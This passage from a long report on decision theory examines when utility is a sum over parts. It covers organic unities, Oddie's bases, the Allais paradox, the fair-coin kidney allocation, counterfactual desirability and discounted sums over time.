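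Clones can also meet Kosoy's conditions for having probabilities. If each clone has its own random device and its own bank account, and their creator cares only about the total, utility is a sum over clones and every combination of choices has a definite value. But clones lack an agreed source of weights outside the utility function. Thirders would give each clone equal weight, while Kosoy would take the weights from the utilities. If one clone's account holds a currency worth twice as much, the two methods give different answers, and we can't tell from either clone's choices which is right.

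## Which parts of the world count as local properties

Steiner and Kosoy argued about sums over days, copies and branches, but neither asked why we should add up those parts. If we can choose any parts, every utility function is a sum, because we can treat each whole outcome as one local property of a single component, so that U(x) = u_1(x). This one-term sum fits every possible table of utilities, but it doesn't determine the value of an outcome missing from the table, because its only term is the outcome's total utility.

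A less extreme choice of components can also remove an interaction. Steiner's game rewards different choices on Monday and Tuesday, so no sum of separate scores for the two days fits it. A sum does fit if the components are Monday's choice and whether the two choices match. It gives 0 to either choice on Monday and 1 to a mismatch. "The same as on Monday" isn't a local property of Tuesday, but that is because we took the days as components.

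If utility is a sum over some set of parts, it is also a sum over the larger parts made by merging them. For example, a sum over hours is also a sum over days, since we can add up the hours in each day. The reverse can fail, because someone may care how the hours of a day fit together. The claim that utility is a sum over parts is therefore stronger when the division is finer, and it is trivially true when the whole world is a single part.

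### Organic unities

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called the exceptions organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish, or a knife and fork that are much more useful together than either is alone. Many philosophers accept Moore's principle, though *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman 2015) casts doubt on it.

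*Brown and Moore vs Dancy* (2009) has a numerical example, in which A takes pleasure in believing that B admires him:

| B's real attitude | A's pleasure alone | B's attitude alone | Sum | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admires A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Is indifferent | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Loathes A | 5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

If a situation without the pleasure is worth only as much as B's attitude, the pleasure adds 15, 3 or −5, depending on what B really thinks.

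Moore would say that the pleasure itself is worth 5 in all three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* traces this to his idea that a thing's non-instrumental value depends only on its intrinsic properties, so its surroundings can't change that value. Jonathan Dancy thinks a part's value can vary with its surroundings. In an earlier paper, *Two kinds of holism about values*, Brown sides with Moore, partly on the grounds that Dancy's view posits more values than it needs to.

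On both views, knowing what the pleasure is worth when B admires A doesn't tell us what it would add in a counterfactual outcome where B loathed him. If we can set the pleasure's score to 15, 3 or −5 to fit each case, the scores do add up to the right total, but we have to know that total first to find the pleasure's score.

*Atomism About Value* (2004) defends the opposite view, that simple features ultimately determine the value of everything and that each contributes the same amount wherever it occurs. An atomist would have to find such features in A's case, perhaps including whether his belief is true.

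### Kagan's charge against contrast arguments

Many arguments in ethics compare two cases that differ in only one respect. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels judged neither case worse than the other, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

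Shelly Kagan named these "contrast arguments" in 1988 and, as Brown reports, said they commit an "additive fallacy" because they rest on the unstated assumption that value is additive. In a sum, replacing letting die with killing changes the total by the same amount in every case, so if it makes no difference in the example of the cousins, it makes none anywhere. But the difference it makes might depend on other factors, such as whether the person wants to die, in which case the example of the cousins would show nothing about euthanasia.

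A view that Graham Oddie attributes to Kant has such an interaction. Happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown gives it these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 for the virtuous person (top row) and subtracts 2 for the vicious person (bottom row), so the interaction is 6 + 2 − 4 − 0 = 4. Someone who used a contrast argument starting from the virtuous person would wrongly conclude that the vicious person should be happy too.

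### Why the naive rule makes everything worthless

Brown thinks that Kant's view looks incompatible with additivity only because people define additivity badly. He takes the parts to be propositions, each of which is a set of possible worlds, and counts one proposition as part of another if the other entails it. "She is happy" is part of "she is virtuous and happy". The obvious rule for adding is

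v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y).

Now let Y be X. "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so v(X) = 2v(X), and v(X) must be 0. The same argument works for every proposition, so the rule gives them all a value of 0.

The rule goes wrong by counting some parts twice. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts this shared part twice. Brown's repaired rule is

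v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

The last term is the most specific part of "X and Y" that shares only the tautology with X, since every proposition entails the tautology. If Y is X, this term becomes "not-X or X", so the rule implies only that a tautology has value 0.

By applying the rule repeatedly, we can divide any complete outcome into parts that each rule out exactly one other outcome. A virtuous and happy person is neither virtuous and unhappy, nor vicious and unhappy, nor vicious and happy, and the value of this outcome is the sum of the values of those three exclusions. With n outcomes there are n exclusions to score and n totals to match, and the equations always have exactly one solution. If S is the sum of all the outcomes' values, ruling out an outcome worth v has the value S/(n − 1) − v. In the Kantian case, this is 12/3 − v = 4 − v:

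| Outcome | Value | Value of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

The first outcome is worth 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, as it should be. The table also gives values to less specific propositions. "Virtuous" rules out the last two outcomes, so it is worth 2 + 4 = 6. "Happy" rules out the two unhappy outcomes, so it is worth 0 + 2 = 2. Their shared part, "virtuous or happy", is worth 2, so the first outcome is again worth 6 + 2 − 2 = 6.

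Because we can do this with any numbers, the repaired rule doesn't constrain the values of complete outcomes. If the first outcome were worth 9 instead of 6, the exclusions would be worth −4, 1, 3 and 5, and the other outcomes would keep their values. We therefore can't infer anything about one outcome's value from the other three. We also can't combine the exclusions in new ways to describe a missing outcome, since every possible case rules out exactly three of the four.

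Brown does find a slight constraint if we also require the values of a proposition and its negation to add up to zero. The values of all the complete outcomes must then also add up to zero. We can always arrange this by subtracting their average from each, which turns 6, 4, 2 and 0 into 3, 1, −1 and −3. This preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the differences between them. Only the ratios of values change. The best outcome is now three times as good as the next instead of one and a half times, but expected-utility calculations don't depend on such ratios.

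One might object that this is cheating, since the values of the parts are supposed to explain the value of the whole. Brown replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers add up. He also finds the explanatory view implausible, because his smallest parts contain the least information and so seem the worst place to start evaluating. But Steiner's use of a sum does require the values of the parts to explain the value of the whole. In Steiner's example, the bettor's £2 on Monday has a value before anyone considers accepting on Monday and declining on Tuesday, and the £2 isn't one of Brown's exclusions.

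The sums in earlier sections don't follow Brown's repaired rule. They add the values of "A on Monday" and "B on Tuesday", which his rule never simply does, because both entail "A on Monday or B on Tuesday" and so overlap in his sense. The sums avoid the absurd result by taking exactly one local property from each component, so they never add the value of Monday's walk to itself. His proof that additivity hardly constrains anything therefore doesn't apply to these sums, which fail whenever the interaction isn't zero.

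### Parts that can exist on their own

The other half of Brown's argument is that the values of some parts don't matter in practice. For example, the proposition that you either win the lottery or are killed can't be true without a more specific proposition being true, and what you think of it depends on which one would be true. Brown calls such parts incomplete.

He considers someone deciding whether to give a person a benefit that will make them happy, without knowing if the person is virtuous. If the probability of virtue is p, the expected value is 6p for giving the benefit and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 for withholding it, so giving it is better if p is more than 1/2. The calculation uses only the values of complete outcomes and doesn't require a value for happiness alone.

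Physical parts are usually complete. A pedal can exist without a bicycle, and a gallery could cut a painting into quarters and hang each one separately. Brown thinks additivity is a significant claim about such parts, and often a false one. A painting may be good because its two halves contrast, although neither half contains any contrast. If each half can be dark or light and only the contrast matters, the four possible paintings have the same pattern of values as Steiner's game.

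For Brown, additivity is significant only where parts can exist on their own. This is a reasonable test of whether a part's value matters by itself, but it doesn't settle which sums can help assign values to missing outcomes. For example, a battery life of 32 hours can't exist without a device, but if the GPS buyer's ratings are additive over features, five ratings determine the other eleven.

A part's value on its own doesn't show what it contributes to a whole. In an example from Paul Weirich's chapter *Separability*, one dash of pepper tastes better than two when eaten alone, but two dashes are better on either a carrot salad or a beet salad. The second dash could add the same value to both salads, yet someone who had tasted only the pepper would expect it to make them worse.

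### Oddie's independent factors

In *Axiological Atomism* (2001), Oddie noticed before Brown did that unrestricted addition gives an absurd result, and he proposed a different solution. As Brown describes it, a factor is a list of features of which exactly one must hold, such as "virtuous" and "vicious". A basis is a set of two or more factors that describes every complete outcome and allows every combination of their features. Oddie counts value as additive if it is a sum over at least one basis.

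In this report's vocabulary, factors are components and features are local properties. Four outcomes fit into a two-by-two table in three different ways, so the Kantian example has three bases. Besides virtue and happiness, we can use a third factor, desert. People get what they deserve if they are virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. Kant's view is a sum over virtue and desert:

| | Gets what they deserve | Doesn't |
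|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 (happy) | 4 (unhappy) |
| Vicious | 2 (unhappy) | 0 (happy) |

Virtue adds 4, desert adds 2, and the interaction is zero.

This repair works only for some assignments of values to the complete outcomes. When the four values are all different, a basis works only if the best and worst values add up to the same total as the middle two. If the virtuous and happy outcome were worth 10, none of the three bases would work. Oddie shows that no basis works for a view on which one outcome is better than the other three and those three are equally good. For example, the bettor who needs exactly £2 for the bus assigns utility 1 to BA and 0 to every other outcome.

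Choosing the basis matters as soon as a value is missing. Suppose we know the values 6, 4 and 2 but not the value of someone being vicious and happy:

| Components | Value of "vicious and happy" |
|---|---|
| Virtue and happiness | 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 |
| Virtue and desert | 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 |
| Happiness and desert | 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 |

All three sums fit the known values, so someone who chooses the components after learning the fourth value can accommodate 0, 4 or 8. Choosing virtue and desert in advance commits a person to predicting 0, which could be wrong.

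The forgetful agent has the same problem. With U(AA) = 0 and U(BB) = 1, if U is a sum over days, then U(AB) + U(BA) = 1. If U is instead a sum over Monday's choice and whether the two choices match, then U(BA) − U(AB) = 1. Kosoy showed that additivity leaves one number undetermined, and the constraint it does impose depends on how we divide the outcomes into properties.

Brown objects that Oddie's definition is arbitrary. It requires the number of complete outcomes to be the product of the numbers of features in the factors, so there is no basis if there are five outcomes, or any other prime number. However, the traveller choosing between home and the coast had exactly five accessible outcomes, and we could still check whether daily scores fitted them. This suggests dropping the requirement that every combination of features be possible. We can't drop every requirement, because if each outcome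 has a local property that no other outcome shares, any set of values fits.

Brown also asks why the parts should have the structure of a basis. Oddie's restriction looks arbitrary if the question is only whether a whole is worth the sum of its parts. But to calculate the value of a missing outcome, we need local properties that also occur in outcomes with known values.

### Adding components until the sum fits

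In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz uses desert in a similar way. When additivity seems to fail, he thinks we should expect to find that we have overlooked something the person values, such as desert in the Kantian case. For example, he likes riding his bike and he likes listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once, which he explains by saying that he also cares about being able to focus. Decision theorists make a related move when they redescribe outcomes to save the sure-thing principle.

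Schwarz regards additivity as a constraint on how to think about value rather than a claim that examples could refute. He accepts that, as a last resort, we can treat the complete outcome as the only thing with ultimate value, though he thinks most value systems aren't like that.

The difficulty begins well before this last resort. If we add desert to virtue and happiness as a third component, the sum can fit any values for the four outcomes, because we can give desert half of the original interaction. For example, a view that gives 1 to virtue with happiness and 0 to the other three outcomes becomes a sum in which each component that is present adds ½ and the constant is −½. Three known values then place no restriction on the fourth.

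An added component is more convincing if it also explains other cases. If Schwarz dislikes music on his bike because he can't focus, we would expect him to dislike phone calls on his bike too, and perhaps to enjoy music on an exercise bike. We couldn't predict either of these preferences from a separate score for "cycling with music".

Schwarz says that the real constraint is separability, which leads to a sum under some technical assumptions. A commenter on his post doubts one of them, restricted solvability. This requires that if one version of a component makes an outcome better than some target and another makes it worse, some version in between makes it exactly as good. Suppose a component records both how happy someone is and whether they deserve it, and the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people. The component's possible values may then fall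 into two ranges with a gap between them. The commenter suggests filling the gap with extra outcomes, and Schwarz agrees that the assumption may not be a serious constraint. But the agent would then have to rank outcomes that might be impossible.

### Weirich's basic desires

In *Separability*, Weirich uses an agent's basic desires to divide a world into parts. He holds that the world's utility, counting only what the agent wants for its own sake, is the sum of the utilities of the basic desires it realises. A desire is basic if it doesn't rest on any other desire of this kind. In his example, an agent has basic desires for health and wisdom. If realising the desire for health has more weight, this is true whichever other basic desires the world realises, because the reasons for the desires are independent.

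Weirich uses "utility" to mean how strongly a rational, ideal agent wants something, not a number constructed from the agent's preferences. He compares this with weight, which is additive by convention if we define it by combining objects on a balance. But if weight is a quantity that also shows in the pull on a spring, whether it is additive is an empirical question. For the same reason, he doesn't rely on Debreu's theorem, which shows only that some sum fits a ranking, not that strengths of desire add up.

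The argument may look circular, since it derives one kind of independence from another. Weirich replies that the premise is about reasons and the conclusion is about utilities. This reply works only if we can identify basic desires without first checking whether their utilities add up, which we sometimes can. Someone who wants a left glove only if they have a right one presumably wants warm hands, and we could find out by asking why they want the glove. It is harder to tell whether a Kantian's basic desire is for happiness, except for the vicious, or for people to get what they deserve. Weirich also limits his claim to ideal agents with basic desires about parts of worlds, so it doesn't imply that ordinary people's desires will add up.

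Even when we know the basic desires, expressing utility as a sum may add little. A player in Steiner's game who wants only the prize has one basic desire, so the sum has one term. Unlike the one-term sum that takes a whole outcome as its property, this one contains information about outcomes we haven't listed, because the rule for winning the prize covers them.

### Causes, places and desires

We can use a sum to infer the value of an unlisted outcome if we chose its parts before we knew the totals and those parts can occur in different combinations. If two parts are causally independent, we can often change one without changing the other, which makes different combinations possible. But someone may still care how the parts combine, as with the dark and light halves of a painting.

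Causal influence doesn't rule out separate evaluation either. In *Separability*, a tennis professional's past training makes future tennis more enjoyable. If the description of the future includes that enjoyment, we can rank futures without referring to the past, because whatever makes the future better also makes the whole world better. A future game should therefore score higher if training has made it more enjoyable.

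An advantage of dividing the world by place or time is that we can draw the boundaries without knowing anyone's preferences. Additivity could then be false, as it is for the painting. The same goes for dividing the world into persons or moments, where adding up the values of the parts is a substantive view about what matters.

Basic desires come closer to what the agent cares about, but one desire can concern several places or days. Steiner's example of the match works because the viewer wants something that happens on Monday, so dividing by days and dividing by desires give the same result. Suppose the viewer also wants to avoid watching television two days in a row and would give up 0.3 to do so. Then watching on both days is worth 0.7, and watching only on Monday is still worth 1. Someone who added daily scores, knowing that the total was 0.7 and that nothing on Tuesday's television mattered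 to the viewer, would wrongly calculate 0.7 for Monday alone. Watching only on Monday still has a definite value, but we need to know about both desires to find it.

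## Preferences about what might have been

Some desires concern what would have happened otherwise. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe someone who turns down a secure job for a more exciting one and ends up unemployed. Unemployment may be worse for this person because they could have had the secure job. A sum over states can't represent such a preference, because it scores each state separately, regardless of what else the agent could have chosen.

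### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that conflicts with expected utility theory. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, set it out with an urn of 100 numbered balls, from which the agent draws one. The prizes are in millions of French francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
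|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses between P1 and Q1, and then between P2 and Q2. Allais thought it reasonable to choose P1 and Q2, and Bradley and Stefánsson report that people in repeated experiments tend to choose this way.

Each ball has probability 1/100. If we multiply the expected utilities by 100, preferring P1 to Q1 means

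100u(100) > 10u(500) + u(0) + 89u(100), or 11u(100) > 10u(500) + u(0).

Preferring Q2 to P2 means

10u(500) + 90u(0) > 11u(100) + 89u(0), or 10u(500) + u(0) > 11u(100).

These contradict each other whatever utilities we give the three prizes, even if those utilities vary from ball to ball. If balls 1–11 are one component and balls 12–100 another, the four acts form a two-by-two table, and a utility function that sums over the components must make U(P1) + U(Q2) − U(Q1) − U(P2) zero. Allais's preferences make it positive. They also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two choices differ only in the prize that both options give on balls 12–100.

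Allais gave two reasons for choosing this way. The first is that P1 guarantees a large prize, which can justify refusing even a tiny risk of getting nothing. The second is that the extra 1 per cent chance of nothing is the only such chance in Q1, while in the second choice it only raises the chance of nothing from 89 to 90 per cent. Later decision theorists treated the choices as evidence about how people behave, but Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais's argument was about "the rational man". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recall that Savage violated his own theory when he first faced the choices, then convinced himself that he had made a mistake.

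### One kidney and two patients

Peter Diamond, another economist, raised a related problem in 1967. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal needs and equal claims. Many people think tossing a fair coin is better than simply giving the kidney to one of them.

If utility depends only on who gets the kidney, tossing a fair coin to choose between Ann and Bob is worth ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob). An average of two numbers can't be greater than both, so no such utility function ranks the toss above both giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Bob. According to *Ellsberg’s Paradox and the Value of Chances*, the intuition that the toss is better also conflicts with John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism.

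We can describe each policy with two letters, the first for who gets the kidney after heads and the second for who gets it after tails. AA and BB ignore the coin, while AB and BA let it decide. If letting it decide is worth 1 and ignoring it is worth 0, the values match those of Steiner's game, and the interaction is again −2. But both choices in Steiner's game take place, while only one of a policy's two choices does, because the coin lands only one way. The value here therefore depends on whether the patient who misses out would have got the kidney if the coin had landed the other way.

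Changing how we combine the states can account for the Allais choices but not for the preference about the kidney. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends a rule that starts from the utility of an act's worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. One of her examples is r(p) = p². If winning nothing, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then P1 is worth 1 and Q1 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, while P2 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and Q2 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. The rule therefore ranks P1 above Q1 and Q2 above P2, which matches the Allais choices. But Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it never values a gamble above its best prize, so it can't rank the coin toss above giving the kidney to either patient.

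### Describing the outcomes more finely

The philosopher John Broome keeps expected utility but redescribes the outcomes. Someone who chose Q1 and draws ball 11 gets nothing and has passed up a sure 100 million. Someone who chose Q2 and draws the same ball also gets nothing, but had no sure prize to pass up. If that difference matters to the agent, Broome treats these as two different outcomes.

Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0, 100 million is worth 10 and 500 million is worth 12, while getting nothing after passing up a sure 100 million is worth −20. Then P1 is worth 10 and Q1 is worth 1.2 − 0.2 + 8.9 = 9.9, while P2 is worth 1.1 and Q2 is worth 1.2. These values give Allais's preferences, P1 over Q1 and Q2 over P2, as does any value below −10 for getting nothing after passing up the sure 100 million. Likewise, "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" can have a higher utility than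 "Bob simply gets the kidney".

Baccelli and Mongin object that such redescriptions are incomplete. An agent who chose P1 and draws one of balls 1–10 might regret missing the 500 million. If that regret lowers the value of the 100 million on those balls from 10 to 8, P1 is worth only 9.8 and the agent should choose Q1 after all. They also object that redescribing the outcomes saves the sure-thing principle only by making it irrelevant. Q1 and Q2 no longer have the same outcome on ball 11, so the principle permits Allais's choices without explaining them. Howard Raiffa had complained in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

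Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, also consider a draw with two stages, the first showing only whether the ball is one of 1–11. If it is, an agent who chose either Q1 or Q2 has a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why drawing ball 11 should then be more disappointing after Q1 than after Q2, because the prizes that the first stage ruled out are bygones. Broome could reply that only the agent who chose Q1 gave up something that was certain from the start. Dismissing this as a bygone assumes that what might have happened doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

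### Combinations that contradict themselves

If the new outcome is only a feeling, it can still be a local property. A pang of regret happens in one state, and a false belief or a drug could cause the same pang in any other state. But the fairness of a coin toss isn't a feeling. Even if the patient who dies never learns how the hospital decided, many people would still think the toss made the decision better.

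The outcome "Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" describes what happens both ways the coin could land, so it isn't local to either. Savage's theory requires a constant act with this outcome. That act would give Bob the kidney whichever way the coin landed, but its outcome says Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way. John could at least imagine a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, but this act contradicts itself. Bradley and Stefánsson note that Broome himself saw that such outcomes conflict with what he calls the rectangular field assumption, that every assignment of outcomes to states is an act the agent can rank.

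Either patient can get the kidney, and the other may or may not have had a chance of getting it, so there are four possible outcomes. With two states, Savage's theory requires 4² = 16 acts. Only four of these are consistent: the two ways of letting the coin decide and the two ways of ignoring it.

Additivity doesn't determine the values of the other twelve acts. If we draw each consistent act as a line joining its outcome after heads to its outcome after tails, no two lines share an end. The lines form no cycle, so any values for the four consistent acts fit a sum. They also form four separate groups, which leaves three numbers free, so each of the other twelve acts can have any value.

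We could also assume, as Savage does, that an outcome has the same utility after heads as after tails. If letting the coin decide is worth 1, the utilities of the two fair outcomes must then average 1, but the constant act for "Bob, after a fair toss" could still be worth 0 or 50. Treating the patients symmetrically would make it 1, though that number would still not be the value of any possible situation.

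Disappointment causes the same trouble, because it depends on comparing the possible results of a single act. Mongin and Baccelli observe that P1 leaves nothing to be disappointed about, and the same is true of any constant act. Regret depends on comparing the chosen act with another one, so it can occur under a constant act. For example, someone could foolishly choose a certain nothing over a certain 100 million and regret it. But in Savage's theory the agent must also compare a certain nothing with a certain 500 million, and in that choice there is no sure 100 million to pass up.

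James Dreier uses such impossible comparisons to test whether a finer description is genuine. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains the test with Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He says that refusing to go mountaineering would look cowardly, so staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering.

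Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers "staying at home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but Dreier thinks a yes would show that Maurice cares what the alternative to staying at home is and isn't simply inconsistent. Mamou objects that another person, Mauricette, could have the same circular preferences because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. She might fail Dreier's test, since she may always prefer skiing in the mountains to staying at home, but her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's.

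### Whether outcomes should be local

Schwarz's *Localism in decision theory* uses "localism" for the view that outcomes may include only features such as money, status or well-being, and not the act, the state or the available alternatives. This view rules out Broome's remedy.

Buchak defends this view in her book *Risk and Rationality*. If an outcome's description can include anything, then for any pattern of choices we can find utilities that make it maximize expected utility. Decision theory then rules out no pattern of choices, and we can't infer an agent's probabilities from their choices, as in the example of food on cold and hot days. If we restrict the descriptions enough to avoid these problems, Buchak argues, no consistent utilities fit the preferences she wants to allow.

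Richard Pettigrew answered the second half of this dilemma with utilities that depend on an outcome's position within its act. Buchak replies with an act whose outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Under her rule with r(p) = p², the act is worth 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. Pettigrew gets the same number as an ordinary expected utility by changing the utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, which gives the best outcome the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from the original utilities should make no difference, but his method then gives 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the outcomes in a different order. Buchak concludes that his numbers can't represent how the agent ranks the finer outcomes.

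Schwarz accepts that without localism, decision theory by itself rules out no behaviour, but he doesn't think it should rule any out. The theory still determines what agents should choose, given their beliefs and desires. If someone's basic desire is to choose one option in the first problem and another in the second, doing so is the right way to satisfy it.

He also denies that anyone could define beliefs and desires by choices alone, since beliefs are connected to perception as well. And if we do want to limit desires, localism is a strange way to do it, because it permits a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217 but forbids a basic desire for fairness.

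Broome limits redescription in another way, treating two outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects this too. Suppose reason requires an agent to value two outcomes equally, but she prefers one of them. Under Broome's rule, her utility function can't represent this preference, so acting on it violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks it is clearer to say that she chooses correctly given an irrational desire. He regards much of the wider dispute as verbal, because economists want to predict what people buy, while philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goal.

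This answers Buchak's objection if the agent's desires are given. The objection still holds if we have to infer them from choices, and impossible combinations add to the problem because no choice could reveal their values.

### Scoring what happens together with what would have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson want to explain why it is better to allocate a kidney by a fair coin toss than to simply hand it to someone. They describe what happens and what would have happened separately, and assign a value to the combination. They don't think it is enough to label one outcome "fair". We also can't write what would have happened into the description of each possible world. Suppose the description of a world where Bob gets the kidney after heads includes "Ann would have got it after tails". We contradict that description if we pair this world with a tails-world where Bob gets the kidney.

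They build on Richard Jeffrey's theory, which treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. In this theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Jeffrey excludes the impossible proposition, so contradictions have no desirability.

Bradley and Stefánsson replace each world with a list (w, w_1, ..., w_n). Here w is the actual world, and w_i is the world that is or would be actual if supposition S_i were true. Each list ω has a probability p(ω) and a utility u(ω). For a proposition X with positive probability,

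Des(X) = Σ u(ω)p(ω) / Prob(X),

where the sum covers the lists that make X true.

For the kidney, the suppositions are "heads" and "tails". If the coin lands heads, we can take the heads-world in the list to be the actual world, an assumption called centring. A list then has to settle how the coin lands, who gets the kidney, and who would have got it on the other side, which makes eight lists, all consistent. Suppose that only the fairness of the procedure matters:

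| | Ann would have got it on the other side | Bob would have got it on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets it | 0 | 1 |
| Bob gets it | 1 | 0 |

Under the policy "Bob after heads, Ann after tails", the list that comes true has a utility of 1 whichever way the coin lands, so the policy's desirability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Giving the kidney to Bob regardless has a desirability of 0. The interaction is still −2, but it is now between what happens and what would have happened, within the utility of a list.

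In the Allais choices, winning nothing after taking a risk is worse if the agent would have been guaranteed a prize by not taking it. The same method therefore handles both cases, while Broome has to add regret to the Allais case and fairness to the other.

A theorem by Ethan Bolker shows which preferences fit this theory. They must be complete, transitive and continuous over a suitably rich set of propositions, and meet two further conditions, neither of which rules out caring about what might have been. The first, averaging, is that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" is never better than the better of them or worse than the worse. The second, impartiality, is that a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally probable gives the same answer whichever third proposition we use in it.

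### Conditions that bring back expected utility

In 1952 the economist Paul Samuelson defended separability by pointing out that a coin can't land both heads and tails, so he saw no reason why the outcome for tails should affect a choice between outcomes for heads. Bradley and Stefánsson think this argument confuses separability with ethical actualism. Ethical actualism holds that only what actually happens matters, whereas separability holds that the value of what would happen if the coin landed one way doesn't depend on what would happen if it landed the other way.

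An agent can accept separability and reject actualism. Suppose that Bob's friend gets 1 for each side of the coin on which Bob gets or would get the kidney:

| | Ann would have got it on the other side | Bob would have got it on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets it | 0 | 1 |
| Bob gets it | 1 | 2 |

Bob's friend values always choosing Ann at 0, letting the coin decide at 1, and always choosing Bob at 2. An agent who cares only about what actually happens, and gives 2 to Bob getting the kidney and 0 to Ann getting it, values the policies the same way. The two agents therefore make the same choices before the toss. But if Ann then gets the kidney, only Bob's friend still cares whether Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way.

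Actualism doesn't guarantee separability either. If only one of two boxes contains a prize, someone who cares only about winning will still be sorry to hear that the other box would have won, because it means their own box is empty.

Assuming centring, Bradley and Stefánsson prove that desirability takes the form of an expected utility exactly when three conditions hold:

- For suppositions that exclude each other, such as heads and tails, the desirability of a combination of claims about what would happen under each is the sum of the claims' desirabilities. (The zero point is the average over all possibilities.)
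- If a supposition is false, it doesn't matter what would have happened had it been true.
- How likely something is to happen under a supposition doesn't depend on whether the supposition is true.

The kidney preference violates the second condition, because if the coin lands heads, it still matters who would have got the kidney had it landed tails. Together, the three conditions also imply that what happens is probabilistically independent of what would have happened under a false supposition. Bradley and Stefánsson find this implausible, since someone who opens one of the two boxes and finds it empty can be certain that opening the other would have won. They conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximize expected utility.

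Followers of Savage could answer that the suppositions in this example are the agent's own acts, and that the states should be the two possible locations of the prize, so that a choice of box has a definite result in each state. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that even if we restrict the theory to complete descriptions of what matters, it requires these descriptions to be independent of each other across suppositions. A theory that applies only when nobody cares about what might have been doesn't cover the Allais and kidney examples.

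Mongin and Baccelli question similar theorems in Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Preferences that meet Bolker's conditions generally fit more than one pair of probability and desirability functions, and the expected utility formula may hold for one pair but not for another. The philosopher James Joyce removes this ambiguity by starting from both the agent's preferences and its judgements about which propositions are more probable. Mongin and Baccelli note that this abandons the usual aim of deriving an agent's beliefs from its preferences alone.

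## Sums over times, people and an infinite universe

Steiner's sum ran over local properties of the whole universe. For sums on that scale, the most commonly proposed components are times and people. In most of the examples so far, every outcome had the same finite set of components. This isn't true when the components are people, because different outcomes contain different people, or when the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many components.

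### Discounted sums over time

Economists usually write the utility of a long series of days as

U = u(x_1) + δu(x_2) + δ²u(x_3) + ...,

where x_t is what happens on day t and δ is a discount factor. If δ = 0.9, a walk worth 1 today is worth 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after.

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out which preferences fit this formula. Apart from technical conditions such as continuity, he needed two assumptions. The first is separability, which means that the ranking of plans for the first two days doesn't depend on what happens on later days. The second is stationarity, which means that if two series begin with the same first day, removing that day and moving everything else one day earlier doesn't change the preference between them.

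Stationarity extends the independence of days 1 and 2 to days 2 and 3, then to days 3 and 4, and so on. By Gorman's theorem on overlapping groups, a sum u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + ... then represents the ranking. Stationarity also requires the scores for days 2, 3, 4, ... to rank series the same way as those for days 1, 2, 3, .... Since such scores are unique apart from their unit and constants, each day's scores are a fixed factor δ times the previous day's, plus a constant.

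Someone may violate stationarity and still have additive utility. For example, they might prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. A sum represents these preferences if tomorrow's weight is much lower than today's and the later weights fall more slowly.

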